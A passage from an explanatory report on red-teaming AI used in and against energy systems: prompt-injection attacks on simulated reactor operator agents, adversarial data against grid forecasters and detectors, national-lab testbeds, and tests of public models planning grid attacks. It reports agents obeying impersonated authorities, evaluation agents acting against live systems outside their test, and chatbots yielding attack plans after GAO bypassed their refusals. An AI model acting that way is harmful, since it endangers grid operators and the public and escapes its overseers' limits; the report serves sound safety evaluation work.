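The collection also excluded sessions with fewer than three hostile messages, which probably lowered the replay's failure rates for every model. A session ends when the plant fails, so this rule removed any attack that had succeeded in one or two messages, even though almost all successful attacks worked within the first three turns.

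A utility choosing between these two models might pick Claude based on the replay results and GPT based on the fresh ones. The fresh run is better evidence of the risk from a real attacker, who would also adapt. The replay is more useful for checking whether a software update has reopened an old weakness, because its messages stay the same.

### Safeguards that worked for only one model

The ten optional safeguards include checks on a message's origin, a two-person rule for serious actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. Switching them all on lowered GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 36.4% to 38.5%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

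The safety adviser made a bigger difference. In normal operation with the other safeguards on, adding it cut GPT's failures from 15 in 72 sessions to 1, while Claude's rose from 24 to 31. That rise could also be chance, but the adviser plainly didn't reduce Claude's failures the way it reduced GPT's.

One possible reason, based on the logs, is that the adviser runs on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Claude-based adviser approved many requests from impersonated authorities that the GPT-based adviser vetoed. The researchers also suspect that some safeguards respond only to properly structured requests for action, and that Claude more often put harmful instructions into ordinary prose. They caution that the largest effects come from one configuration and one random seed.

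If the finding holds, certifying the parts of such a system separately won't be enough. A supplier could truthfully report that its adviser cut successful attacks from 21% to 1%, yet a utility could install the same product with a different model and get no benefit. The utility would have to test the adviser together with the agents it advises, and retest them whenever either changes. The fictional town's limiter doesn't have this problem, because its limits hold whichever model sends the recommendation. Separate parts can also share a weakness in their inputs. Xia (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a safety check offers little assurance when it relies on the same corrupted data as the agent.

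### Limits of the simulated plant

The reactor is a text simulator with 14 variables, such as pressure and temperature. Its failure rates are some evidence of whether a team of agents will act on hostile messages, but they don't indicate how often an attack would damage a real plant, because the simulator does not reproduce reactor physics in detail.

Half of the configurations begin with a coolant leak, which degrades one of the safety functions even without an attacker. The main results don't include how often the same teams failed when handling the leak without an attacker, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. A real supervisor could catch more bad requests than the rule-based stand-in did, or fewer at the end of a night shift.

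All four models are small, although Lee and colleagues describe them as frontier models. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the cheaper members of their families, and the other two are compact open-weight models. The much stronger models released since then might spot an impostor more reliably, but a utility would need to run the test to find out. The researchers designed the simulation and attack collection for reuse, so testing a newer model would be fairly easy. Generating fresh attacks would require a new attacker, however, because the researchers kept the inner workings of theirs private.

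### Attacks on forecasts

Researchers attack forecasting models by altering their input numbers, because these models turn whatever numbers they get into a prediction. Unlike an operator agent, they can't ask a colleague whether a strange input is genuine.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a neural network to predict German electricity prices and tested attacks on it using data from November 2024. Their attacker knew the whole model and could alter the demand, wind and solar forecasts used as its inputs. Without an attack, flexible scheduling cut the simulated factories' electricity costs by 3.2% to 8.3%, depending on their spare capacity.

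When the attacker made changes small enough to be hard to spot, the factories kept about 90% of those savings. With changes five times as large, the most flexible factories lost all of the savings. Kortmann and Cramer judged what was hard to spot by looking at graphs of the altered data, so an automatic check might catch smaller changes.

Their more useful finding is that forecast error is a poor guide to harm. One attack tried to make the price forecast as wrong as possible, and another tried to distort the factories' schedules. The first caused two to three times as much forecast error but cost the factories much less money. Suppose electricity costs €40 in one hour and €80 in the next, and a factory can run in only one of them. If the forecast is €10 and €50, it is wrong by €30 for each hour, but the factory still picks the cheaper one. If the forecast is €62 and €58, it is wrong by only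 €22 for each hour, but the factory picks the more expensive one.

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker with less knowledge, who could query a demand-forecasting model and tamper with some of the meters that feed it, but could not see inside the model. This is more realistic, especially if the model runs on a cloud service that outsiders can query. They tried two existing attack methods on three sets of consumption data and built a system to detect and repair the altered readings.

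Their best detector scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The anomaly detector supplied with a commercial forecasting model never scored above 0.32. That detector looks for unusual data in general, whereas the researchers trained theirs on labelled examples of clean and attacked data. Neither attack method was designed to evade the researchers' detector, so the high scores don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

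Repairing the data could greatly reduce an attack's effect and still leave a poor forecast. In one case, repairs cut the effect on the forecast by 89%, from 10.4 to 1.1 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the error of a flat line drawn at the average of the correct forecast. The repaired forecast was therefore still slightly worse than a flat line. Repairs also worked less well in rare conditions, when grid operators most need a good forecast. They removed 29% of the distortion in the input data in those conditions, compared with 62% in ordinary ones.

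### Attacks on detectors

Grid companies can also use AI to detect attacks. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested a detector on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. It achieved an averaged F1 score of 0.97 on clean data, but the score fell to 0.33 when an attacker chose false measurements to fool it. A detector that never raised an alarm would also score 0.33 on this test, because it had equal numbers of normal and attacked cases.

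The false measurements all obeyed the simulator's power flow equations, so a conventional check for inconsistent data would have missed them too. When the test was repeated with no meters on some lines, the detector caught only 26% of attacks. Retraining it on examples of such attacks raised this to 53% but slightly reduced its accuracy on clean data.

The attacker had considerable advantages. It knew the grid's layout and could try out false measurements on the detector until one worked. The simulator also used simplified equations, and the fuller calculations used in real control rooms may still flag an attack that satisfies the simplified ones. On a separate set of recordings from grid equipment, Hoque and colleagues let an attacker edit the detector's inputs directly. This cut the detector's score to 0.34, but they label the attack infeasible and treat the result as a worst case.

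Falsified measurements can also escape detection without doing much damage. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that making an attack harder for AI detectors to catch generally weakens its physical effect. Testers who look only at a detector's miss rate can therefore overestimate the danger.

Some detectors are weaker than their published scores suggest, even before anyone attacks them. Researchers often shuffle recorded data before dividing it into training and test sets. Readings taken half a second apart are nearly identical, so the test set ends up containing near-copies of the training examples. Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 on shuffled recordings, but an average of 0.88 when they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. It scored 0.80 in the strictest version of this test, which held back the last quarter of each recording. Even that score may be too high,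 because each type of attack came from its own recording session and the detector might have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack.

In tests on real control traffic, a detector given only message headers caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but 11% to 35% of those that falsified the values inside them. More training can't fix this, because headers don't contain the values.

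Much of the testing of AI that diagnoses power line faults isn't red-teaming, because it involves damaged data but no attacker. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) removed measurements and lowered the sampling rate in a simulated grid. The model still identified the type of fault reliably, but it was worse at locating faults, especially without current measurements. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) lists resistance to adversaries among the subjects that still need research.

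### Attacks on automatic controllers

An attack on a controller can affect the grid directly. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that relieves overloaded lines by changing how a simulated 14-point grid is connected. When a second program disturbed the agent, the grid ran for about 95% as long as usual before failing completely. For example, if the grid would normally last 1,000 steps, it would last about 950 with the disturbance. A utility would also want to know how often the grid failed, which this measure does not show.

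*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a better range of tests, exposing its local grid controller to random noise, an attacker who can only query it, and an attacker with full access to the model. If the controller copes with noise but fails against the query-only attacker, ordinary reliability testing would have missed the problem. If it fails only against the attacker with full access, keeping the model secret offers some protection until someone steals it.

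Developers can also train controllers on attacks, as *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) does with falsified voltage readings. They then need to test the controller on attacks that weren't in its training.

| Experiment | AI system | What the attacker could do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Team of operator agents | Send messages and read brief feedback | Loss of a safety function |
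| Kortmann and Cramer | Price forecaster | See the whole model and alter its inputs | Factories' electricity costs |
| Shi and colleagues | Demand forecasters | Query the model and tamper with some meters | Detection of attacks and distortion of the forecast |
| Hoque and colleagues | Attack detector | Know the grid, query the detector and falsify measurements | Detection score and missed attacks |
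| *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* | Controller for overloaded lines | Disturb the controller | Time until the grid failed |

Only the first and last of these experiments measured an unsafe state of a plant or grid. A missed alarm or distorted forecast may lead to one, depending on what operators and other equipment do next. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) sets out a way to trace how an attacker who can only query a demand forecasting model could distort its forecast and so affect the plan for reconnecting customers after an outage.

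Even a test that goes that far is still a simulation. Real relays take time to act, meters drift and messages arrive late, so an AI system that behaves well in software may behave differently under these conditions. The fault-location researchers recommend connecting physical equipment to a simulated grid as the next step.

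## What the national laboratories' testbeds can measure

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have the equipment for this step. In 2026 one of them, Lawrence Livermore in California, launched two testbeds for evaluating AI in the energy sector. No rule requires a utility or supplier to use them. The laboratories have published very few results from attacks on AI, and none appears to have reported publicly that a poor result stopped a deployment.

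### From simulation to real equipment

A live grid is a bad place for red-team testing. A successful attack could cut power to a hospital. Even a failed attack is hard to learn from, because demand, weather and the state of the network change before anyone can repeat it. Testers also need to study rare combinations, such as a line failure during a storm while a sensor gives false readings, and no utility would create one on purpose on its own grid.

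Simulation avoids these problems by calculating how a grid would behave. It makes thousands of trials practical, but it contains only what its developers thought to include.

Emulation adds real software to a simulation. *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* (2026), from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL), describes the ARIES facility, which runs the operating systems, applications and communication protocols found in live grids. In a simple simulation, an operator agent might receive the town's demand as a number from another program. In an emulated control room, that number travels through the kind of software and network a utility uses, and it can arrive late or not at all.

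Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects physical equipment to a simulated grid. For example, the simulator calculates the voltage at a solar inverter, a power supply reproduces that voltage, and the inverter's real response goes back into the simulation.

Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* follows an AI controller that coordinates inverters and batteries from simulation to the field. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, said that simulations miss communication problems. With real inverters in the loop, the team could see whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late. The team then tested it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, leaving it on for one full day and off for another. The controller brought a voltage that typically runs about 5% high closer to its target. Two days are weak evidence,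 since weather and demand differ from day to day. Sandia describes disturbances and slow data links but does not mention a red team, so the result mainly concerns ordinary performance.

A "hardware in the loop" test can still simulate some of the hardware's responses. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage* (2023) describes an AI defence that adjusts batteries and solar inverters during a cyberattack, in a scenario set on Ocracoke Island, North Carolina. Real solar panels and Tesla batteries supplied measurements, but the batteries could not carry out the kind of command the AI issued, so the researchers simulated their response. The experiment therefore could not measure how real batteries would have reacted.

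The same project produced one of the few published laboratory results from a red team attacking grid AI. In simulation, a team led by Siemens wrote a program that searched for the most damaging attacks, scoring them by measures such as how many loads lost power and for how long. In one of Berkeley's own experiments with a fixed attack, the AI had cut voltage imbalance by about a percentage point. The Siemens team found situations in which the AI was ineffective, including one where the attack kept changing and the imbalance kept growing. Its main conclusion was that the AI performed worse against attacks outside its training set.

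### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced the Mjölnir testbed on April 14. CESER is the department's cybersecurity and emergency office. Users upload a model, run adversarial tests on it and measure how likely it is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive or proprietary data, and how it performs during a failure or compromise.

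A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A demand forecaster might resist false meter readings but let an outsider work out a factory's consumption from its forecasts. Mjölnir also lets a utility compare several models to see which is most robust and by how much. Such comparisons need care, since new attacks reversed the ranking of two models in the South Korean reactor experiment. A utility that rents a closed model has no model files to upload, so its supplier would probably have to take part.

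On July 16, the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The department justifies Stormbreaker by arguing that an agent's performance depends on the model, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment, but an ordinary benchmark changes only the model.

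Stormbreaker's first method, **configuration transfer**, changes one or more of these components and measures the effect in a controlled experiment. Suppose the fictional town's utility tested its solar agent this way. These figures are invented:

| Configuration | Unsafe recommendations in 100 attack trials |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 12 |
| Different language model | 9 |
| New instruction to check line status against switch sensors | 3 |
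| New tool for searching old maintenance records | 27 |
| Different language model and the new instruction | 10 |

The search tool more than doubled the failures, perhaps because it gave attackers another place to put false text. The new instruction helped the original model a great deal. The drop from 12 to 9 with a different model could easily be due to chance.

The last row matters most because it shows an effect that testers can't find by changing one component at a time. If the instruction had helped both models equally, the utility would have expected two or three failures from the combination, but it got ten. Similarly, in the reactor experiment, a safety adviser protected a team using one model but not a team using another.

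Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three options for each of the six components make 729 configurations. At 100 trials per configuration and ten minutes per trial, one simulator would need about 500 days. Changing one component at a time takes 13 configurations and about nine days. To test combinations, testers would have to choose those whose components are most likely to interact, or run many simulators at once.

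**Limit discovery** makes a scenario harder in steps until the model fails. Here the invented test takes more and more of the grid's sensors out of service:

| Sensors out of service | Unsafe recommendations in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 18 |

A utility can compare this table with its own records. If its worst storm knocked out five sensors, it should have staff take over before the agent loses that many. A single pass mark would not show the utility when to make that switch. However, zero failures in 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the agent may start to fail with fewer sensors missing than the table suggests. The limit also applies only to missing sensors, and an agent that copes with losing four might still accept a forged document as real.

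The department announced both methods without giving results for any model. Stormbreaker can also help assess how useful an AI system would be to an attacker, so some detailed results may be unsuitable for publication.

### What the other laboratories add

Idaho National Laboratory can test AI on a full-size grid. The laboratory's *A decade in the making, Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid* (2022) describes the grid, which cost nearly $40 million and has 16 miles of transmission line, up to 32 miles of distribution line and a rating of 138 kilovolts. Its command centre can isolate sections for risky demonstrations. Running 3,000 attack trials on it would be impractical, so its main value for AI testing is as a check on simulators. Andy Bochman, the laboratory's grid strategist, told Energy Central that researchers can improve their models when the grid behaves differently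 from what they predicted.

The Idaho laboratory's AI programme is Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes it as voluntary and modelled on an existing federal programme that looks for security flaws in industrial control equipment. After a workshop where suppliers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of AI, the laboratory and its industry partners started a project called AMARANTH to work on safety and resilience. In August 2025, TAIGR's working groups still had to develop the test procedures. The laboratory does not appear to have published results from an attack on AI through TAIGR or AMARANTH since then.

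ARIES emulates communications better. It can emulate an entire utility's networks while running several large grid experiments, and connect them to wind turbines, batteries of several megawatts and other physical devices. It can also combine a cyberattack with a natural disaster, which would suit testing an agent that must respond to a storm while some of the messages it receives are false.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes a project with Cornell Tech to write a structured red-teaming method for AI that detects and counters attacks on groups of inverters. Berkeley leads the wider project, and Siemens is again a partner. Hardware testing comes in its second phase. The laboratory's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* lists another project, Cyber-GOAT, in which researchers are building an AI tool to red-team operational technology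 by itself.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, attacks models on a much larger scale. The laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that its Photon software can send a model 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts an hour on the Frontier supercomputer. These prompts are meant to unlock behaviour the developer restricted. Photon starts with published attacks and refines the ones that work. Its attacking programs share their results and keep attacking until the model's performance stops getting worse.

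This is close to an adaptive attacker who can make a very large number of attempts. But each attempt builds on earlier ones, so the 3/n rule would not apply even if all 60,000 failed. Photon targets only the model, so a successful jailbreak does not show that an agent would push a grid's voltage outside its limits. An agent can also give bad advice without being jailbroken.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, has a steady supply of real operators, which the other laboratories mostly lack. The laboratory's *Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center* describes two working control rooms with commercial software and real utility data. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) explains how researchers study the staff who train there. In earlier work with four utilities, a trainer paused simulations to ask operators what had happened, what it meant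 and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5.

In the current work, researchers plan to compare the screens an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence. They score the content as:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The score is the number of correct steps divided by the total number of correct, unnecessary and missed steps. If the ideal sequence has five screens and an operator opens four of them plus one other, the score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. A separate score for order divides the length of the longest correctly ordered series by the number of steps that appear in both the operator's sequence and the ideal one. If three of those four screens came in the right order, the order score would be 3 / 4, or 0.75.

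Although none of this is red-teaming, the method could measure the share of bad recommendations that operators fail to catch, which the fictional town had to guess. Researchers would give crews a mix of sound and dangerous advice from an AI system and count how often they followed the dangerous advice. The result might underestimate the true share, since people in a training exercise expect something to go wrong.

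In July 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate AI tools for grid emergencies in these control rooms (*PNNL and Amazon Partner to Advance AI Tools*, 2026). A shared national testbed for control-room AI is further away. DISTRIBUTECH's *Control Room of the Future: An Inquiry of Industry Needs* (2026), which announced a February workshop, said the department was still assessing gaps in its testbeds. In July, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026) reported that several laboratories were evaluating whether to build a shared one.

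### Who pays and who sees the results

| Facility | Distinctive strength | Known funding | Published results from attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjölnir and Stormbreaker (Livermore) | Comparing models and agent configurations | Energy Department; no user fees announced | None found |
| TAIGR and AMARANTH (Idaho) | Full-size grid | Energy Department's Grid Deployment Office, for AMARANTH | None found |
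| ARIES (Rockies) | Emulated utility networks with real devices | CESER, for the inverter project | Research papers; no ratings of commercial products found |
| Photon (Oak Ridge) | Automated attacks in very large numbers | Energy Department laboratory and supercomputer | Speed of testing; no ratings of energy products found |
| Control rooms (Pacific Northwest) | Real operators | Energy Department's Office of Electricity, the laboratory and industry partners | None found; some findings on operators |
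| Battery defence project (Berkeley) | Search for attacks outside the training set | CESER | Yes, in 2023 |

MeriTalk reported that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would shift cybersecurity research funds towards AI-FORTS, the programme behind Livermore's testbeds.

The laboratories have not announced a general rule on who sees a company's results. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* promises public access to research "whenever possible", and TAIGR promises a transparent method, but a company can use a public method and keep its score private. A utility may well have rejected an AI product after a bad test without telling anyone, though the laboratories could not have forbidden the utility to use it.

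Idaho National Laboratory does publish test results for other equipment. *INL leads testing of next-generation power lines* (May 2026) announced a free website with more than 50 evaluations of advanced power-line conductors, covering wildfire heat, ice and mechanical fatigue. Publishing AI results is riskier, because a description of how an AI system fails is much more useful to a hacker than data on how a cable breaks. But the laboratories could still publish a product's failure rate without describing the attacks.

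### Comparable facilities in Europe

The European Commission lists three EU-funded projects, EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard, that are developing facilities for testing AI in energy. They use digital twins, which are detailed simulations of particular real systems, partly to study how energy systems respond to cyberattacks. AI-EFFECT links existing laboratories instead of building a new one. Industrial News' *Project AI-EFFECT to establish energy sector AI use cases* places its demonstrations in Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Germany.

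The European projects put more weight on agreed criteria and open access. Dognini writes in *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition* that AI-EFFECT will assess systems against defined performance and compliance criteria before companies use them widely. This is consistent with the EU AI Act's requirement for testing against preset thresholds. Under the EU's call for such facilities, CORDIS's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*, they should become common resources open to everyone in the sector. Red-teaming of the AI itself is less prominent in these plans than at Livermore.

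### How far a result carries over to one utility

Some testbed results apply more widely than others. If a language model obeys a forged instruction at Livermore, it will probably obey it at a utility with the same model, instructions and tools. The physical effect depends on the local network because, as Darbali-Zamora put it, "Every location is unique". In the fictional town, accepting 5 MW of solar when demand is 3 MW gives a voltage of 1.03 with both lines working. In a neighbouring town with a weaker connection, where k is 0.025 instead of 0.01, the same advice gives 1.06, over the limit.

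A failure in a testbed is usually more informative than a pass. A pass covers only the tested configuration and the attacks the testers tried, while one serious failure gives every customer with the same product a reason to ask the supplier for a repair.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, write that companies need to tune models to the environment where they will work. The tuned model is no longer quite the one the laboratory tested. Large utilities can check the difference on their own testbeds or with research partners. Smaller ones often lack the freedom to experiment, so they depend most on tests done by others.

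As a partial remedy, Berkeley's project added its AI defence to simulation software from the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, so that a utility could upload a model of its own network and try attacks on it. Other laboratories could package their attack tests in the same way, which would cost a small utility far less than an experiment with real equipment. The utility would still have to check its network model against the real grid.

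## Tests of whether public models help people attack energy systems

The laboratories' testbeds are mostly for AI that an energy company would use itself. But attackers can also use AI, even against a utility that uses none, and testing for that risk means examining the public models available to them. In spring 2026, US government auditors obtained usable plans for attacking the electrical grid from two popular chatbots. By May, one model had carried out a simulated attack on an industrial control system from start to finish.

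### Capability and safeguards

A model's safeguards are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. A capability test, like many of CAISSI's, measures what the model can do with those safeguards reduced or switched off. A safeguard test measures what the released product will do for someone who wants to cause harm, including someone who keeps trying after a refusal.

Tests with safeguards off and tests of the released version can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A completes a simulated attack on a power company in 90% of attempts with its safeguards off, but the released version refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests. Model B completes the attack in only 36% of attempts and never refuses. Someone who asks once gets a working attack from A about 0.9% of the time and from B 36% of the time, so B is more dangerous with that user. But someone who knows how to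 bypass A's safeguards gets a working attack from it 90% of the time, which makes A the more dangerous model for a skilled attacker to use.

For open-weight models, the results of capability tests matter more than the results of refusal tests. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so its safeguards offer little protection against a determined attacker.

### The Frenos study of attack plans

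The cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reported the results on October 21 in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to reach a given objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan.

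| Models | Successful attempts at a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | Roughly 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Sabin does not explain how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded, and the meaning of the 90% figure depends heavily on that. If Frenos checked each plan against a simulated network, the best models nearly always found a route that would work there. If another language model graded the plans, they may only have looked convincing.

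The low scores of three frontier models are also hard to interpret, because the models may have been worse at planning or may have refused requests. A model that refused 70% of the requests and succeeded at the rest would score 30%, the same as a model that always tried and failed 70% of the time. The published figures don't separate refusals from failed attempts, so they mix capability with safeguards.

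Frenos did not name the models, so a utility can't tell whether a product it uses runs on one of the top three, and the developers can't easily dispute or repeat the result. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model had 252. That is enough to distinguish 90% from 36.2%, but the difference between 36.2% and 31.9% could easily be due to chance.

Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells a platform for simulated penetration tests of operational technology. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes the platform. The scores could also be too low. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, said that the researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide the models and that a better one might have raised the scores.

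Even a sound plan works only if the attacker can get into the network, the equipment matches the description, and the staff who monitor it don't notice the attacker. The study gave its models target information that a real attacker would first have to collect.

### The UK's simulated industrial network

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests whether models can carry out attacks, not just plan them. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model, acting as an agent, must complete every step of an attack itself. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

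In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model could not complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The model finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that this attack would take a human expert 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

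That changed within weeks. In the institute's May results, Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Ten attempts give only a rough rate. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 is 11% to 60%, using the same Wilson formula as for the reactor experiment. Scores on long attacks can also change quickly, because one failed step can end the attempt. If all seven steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% overall success rate would mean a success rate of about 84% on each step. Raising that to 95% would raise the overall rate to 70% (0.95^7).

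The AI Security Institute's newest result comes from a harder range called Zero Energy. Despite its name, it simulates a corporate network, not industrial equipment. It has stronger security controls than the earlier company network, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. On December 1, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

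Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). But Thesis9 also reports a setup error that gave the model a head start, which this calculation can't correct for.

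This result matters to energy companies mainly because of where Mythos Preview got stuck in April. An attacker often has to cross a company's business network to reach its control systems, and the newest models are much better at crossing that network. They would probably do better on Cooling Tower than Mythos Preview did in May, but a company-network score doesn't measure how well they would handle the industrial steps.

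All of these ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. The AI Security Institute's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, have had no active defenders, and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added stronger controls but still had no security team watching. A utility with a staffed security centre would have some chance of stopping a five-hour attack, but a small utility without night staff might not notice it until morning.

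### Tests on real controllers

Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested models on physical equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated testbed in Virginia that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set, and in the last test one model took control of the arm and moved it.

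Unlike the models in the Frenos study, these models received no engineering documents. In one run, a model got from the outer boundary of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, which is much too fast for a defence that relies on someone reading an alert and calling a colleague.

A model reached each of the eight objectives at least once, but Pogorelec does not report how many attempts that took, so the result does not give a success rate. Some defences held for a time. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action, so a person took part in the step that matters most for safety.

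The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster. Booz Allen compared a single run to days of work by several specialists. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate study in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers used by water utilities and other industries.

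Some evidence also comes from real misuse. In May, the security company Dragos reported that an intruder in several Mexican government networks had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, and that the AI had identified a water-sector system as a possible route to operational technology. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. As in Booz Allen's laboratory, the AI reduced the time and expertise needed but did not produce a new kind of attack.

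Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, which also depends on a model's tools and its freedom to act. Thomas made much the same point about the Frenos study. If this is right, a developer's pre-release score can come to understate the risk when someone builds better tools, even though the model hasn't changed.

### When a capability test gets out

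Testing a model's ability to attack can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges in a total of 122 runs. The agents had internet access, which made the test more realistic, but in a few runs they acted against live systems outside the test. OpenAI writes that the institute identified 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 involved another laboratory's models.

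The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most testing, with tighter limits on internet access and with people or software monitoring the runs in real time.

A range for energy systems needs even stricter isolation. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might disrupt a live plant. This risk is a good reason to run such tests at facilities like Idaho's and Livermore's rather than skip them. Cutting off the internet does make the tests less accurate, because real attackers have access to it.

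### The GAO's covert test

*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, November 2026) describes a test of the safeguards on the four most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as members of the public and tried to get attack plans from them. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. The report labels the chatbots A to D, so readers can't tell which two produced the plans for the grid.

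All four produced information that someone could use to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Both grid plans were for physical attacks, not hacking.

GAO staff agreed with experts on which parts of each attack plan the chatbots produced could be safely checked, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. These checks provide stronger evidence than a grader's opinion that an answer looks dangerous, but they do not prove that the attack would have had the intended effect. To estimate how many customers would lose power, and for how long, engineers would need to simulate the damage on a model of that grid.

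Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO then got past them with common techniques. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have passed all four products. Any testing the developers did before release left weaknesses that a persistent user could find in a day, so a useful safeguard test has to continue after the model refuses.

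GAO tried the grid scenario on only two chatbots, so the test shows that their safeguards could fail but not how often they would. The developers may have changed the chatbots since the spring, and company officials told GAO they would keep improving safety.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, which weakens the claim that AI gives attackers secret knowledge. But the chatbots compiled it in hours, and GAO says this would otherwise have taken weeks or months. That speed is useful to attackers because it might keep some of them from giving up.

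The physical plans also expose a gap in the federal scheme. The government's classified benchmark measures a model's hacking ability, but a model that scores zero could still help someone plan a purely physical attack. Developers who want to protect the grid have to test for both hacking ability and help with physical attacks.

### How often safeguards hold

Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to developers, ran a larger test of refusals. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts in September. A language model judged the answers and counted a violation when an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model had a violation rate below 16%, and the two best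 had rates below 1%.

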